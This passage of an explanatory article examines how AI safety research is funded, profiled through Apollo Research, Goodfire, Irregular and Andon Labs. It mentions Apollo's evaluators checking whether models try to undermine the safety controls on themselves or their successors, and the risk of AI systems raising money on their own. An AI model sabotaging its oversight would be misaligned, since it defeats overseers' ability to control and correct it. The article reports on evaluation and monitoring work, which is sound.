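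The difference between donor and investor funding matters more if safety research becomes expensive. Hobbhahn expected that by 2026 or 2027 an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety work, such as systems that design and run their own tests. He thinks donors should pay for some of this, but investors can generally provide large sums faster.

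Investors sometimes fund protection against harms that are not yet visible. When Sequoia Capital helped lead an $80 million investment in Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking abilities, Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire said "the real AI security threats haven't emerged yet". But such investors expect a return far above what they put in, which increases the pressure on companies to follow whichever customers are growing fastest.

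Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration when a researcher doesn't yet know whether an idea could support a company. If the idea turns out to be a viable product, the payment would become a share in a public benefit corporation. Otherwise, it would become a donation to a non-profit. The researcher would not have to promise investors a business at the start.

### How four early firms have fared

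Apollo Research began as a non-profit project that studied deceptive AI and later became a public benefit corporation. In November 2026, it announced that six of its evaluators would work inside OpenAI. They will check whether models try to undermine the safety controls on themselves or their successors. Until then, developers had brought in outside reviewers only after training, shortly before a model's release, according to 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*.

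The pilot will last four months and produce two independent reports, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, but it has no announced start date. Under the terms described in UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo Research will be able to read available records of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI chooses which of its staff the evaluators may speak to and can limit the evidence they publish. Under the same terms, OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

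The company's early work won it this access, but it is less clear whether that work has produced a good business. It also sells its monitor to ordinary firms, which could be the transfer Hobbhahn hopes for or the drift he fears. The evaluators' work at OpenAI is some evidence against drift, because they are studying a danger that hardly any ordinary customers pay to prevent.

Of the companies that started early, Goodfire received the most valuable offer as a result, but turned it down. ITHome reports that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, which was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. Goodfire had built its technology before OpenAI's crisis, so it was ready when a developer wanted help. Most results of its work inside OpenAI will go to OpenAI's research staff, and Goodfire plans to publish some over time.

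Irregular found paying customers sooner, announcing in September 2025 that it had reached millions of dollars in annual revenue (Irregular, 2025). OpenAI had cited its tests in reports on three models, and Anthropic and the British government used its method for scoring how hard a hacking task is. Irregular also works on protecting models from attack, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* (2025). The announcement came ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it shows that developers would pay to test for harms that were not yet visible. It doesn't show how the incidents of 2026 affected Irregular's sales.

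Andon Labs abandoned its first idea while it was at Y Combinator. Three weeks later it had revenue from a different project, which made it easy to raise money. Petersson says the founders hadn't settled on a product but had found a good customer to build for, with help from introductions by people in AI safety. He says Y Combinator's network then led to a second large customer. His essay explains how the company survived until it had customers, but it gives no sales figures, so it doesn't establish how large the business had become by late 2026.

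Andon Labs' best-known test, Vending-Bench, makes a model run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. The company designed it partly because an AI system that could raise money by itself might be dangerous. The test can warn of that danger, but developers have also quoted their scores when launching new models. They could use the test to make models better at business, which could bring the danger closer.

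All four firms found someone willing to pay for or invest in their work before a catastrophe, which counts against the claim that early builders cannot survive. But they are among the best-known firms in the field, and start-ups that ran out of money while waiting are much harder to find. The four firms' money came mainly from AI developers, researchers, governments and investors. Ordinary companies are the largest group of possible buyers, but so far they have been important mainly as customers for Apollo Research's monitor.

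### What the advocates would leave to non-profits

Hobbhahn thinks some safety work should stay out of for-profit companies. He would keep almost all theoretical work in non-profits, including research into what it means for a system to have goals, because the pressure to find a customer would push researchers towards work that is easier to sell. He says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center should probably not seek profit. He would also leave most work on AI governance to non-profits, apart from some consulting. For other research that might earn money, but too little to interest investors, he suggests a non-profit, a small consultancy or a division that a larger organisation is prepared to run at a loss.

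Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund for AI safety start-ups, argues in Transformer that safety can't grow on philanthropy and regulation alone. But he thinks markets are unlikely to solve some of the worst dangers, including misaligned AI that threatens human survival and governments that use AI surveillance to hold power permanently. He wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research to address those dangers.

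The equilibrium post recommends donating to political campaigning on extinction risk and to ways of verifying that countries comply with an AI treaty. AI developers have no commercial reason to fund either, so donations are unlikely to replace money that developers would have spent. Verification tools would also take a long time to develop and have no customers until governments signed a treaty, so the case for building them ahead of demand is clearer than it is for most products that start-ups now sell.
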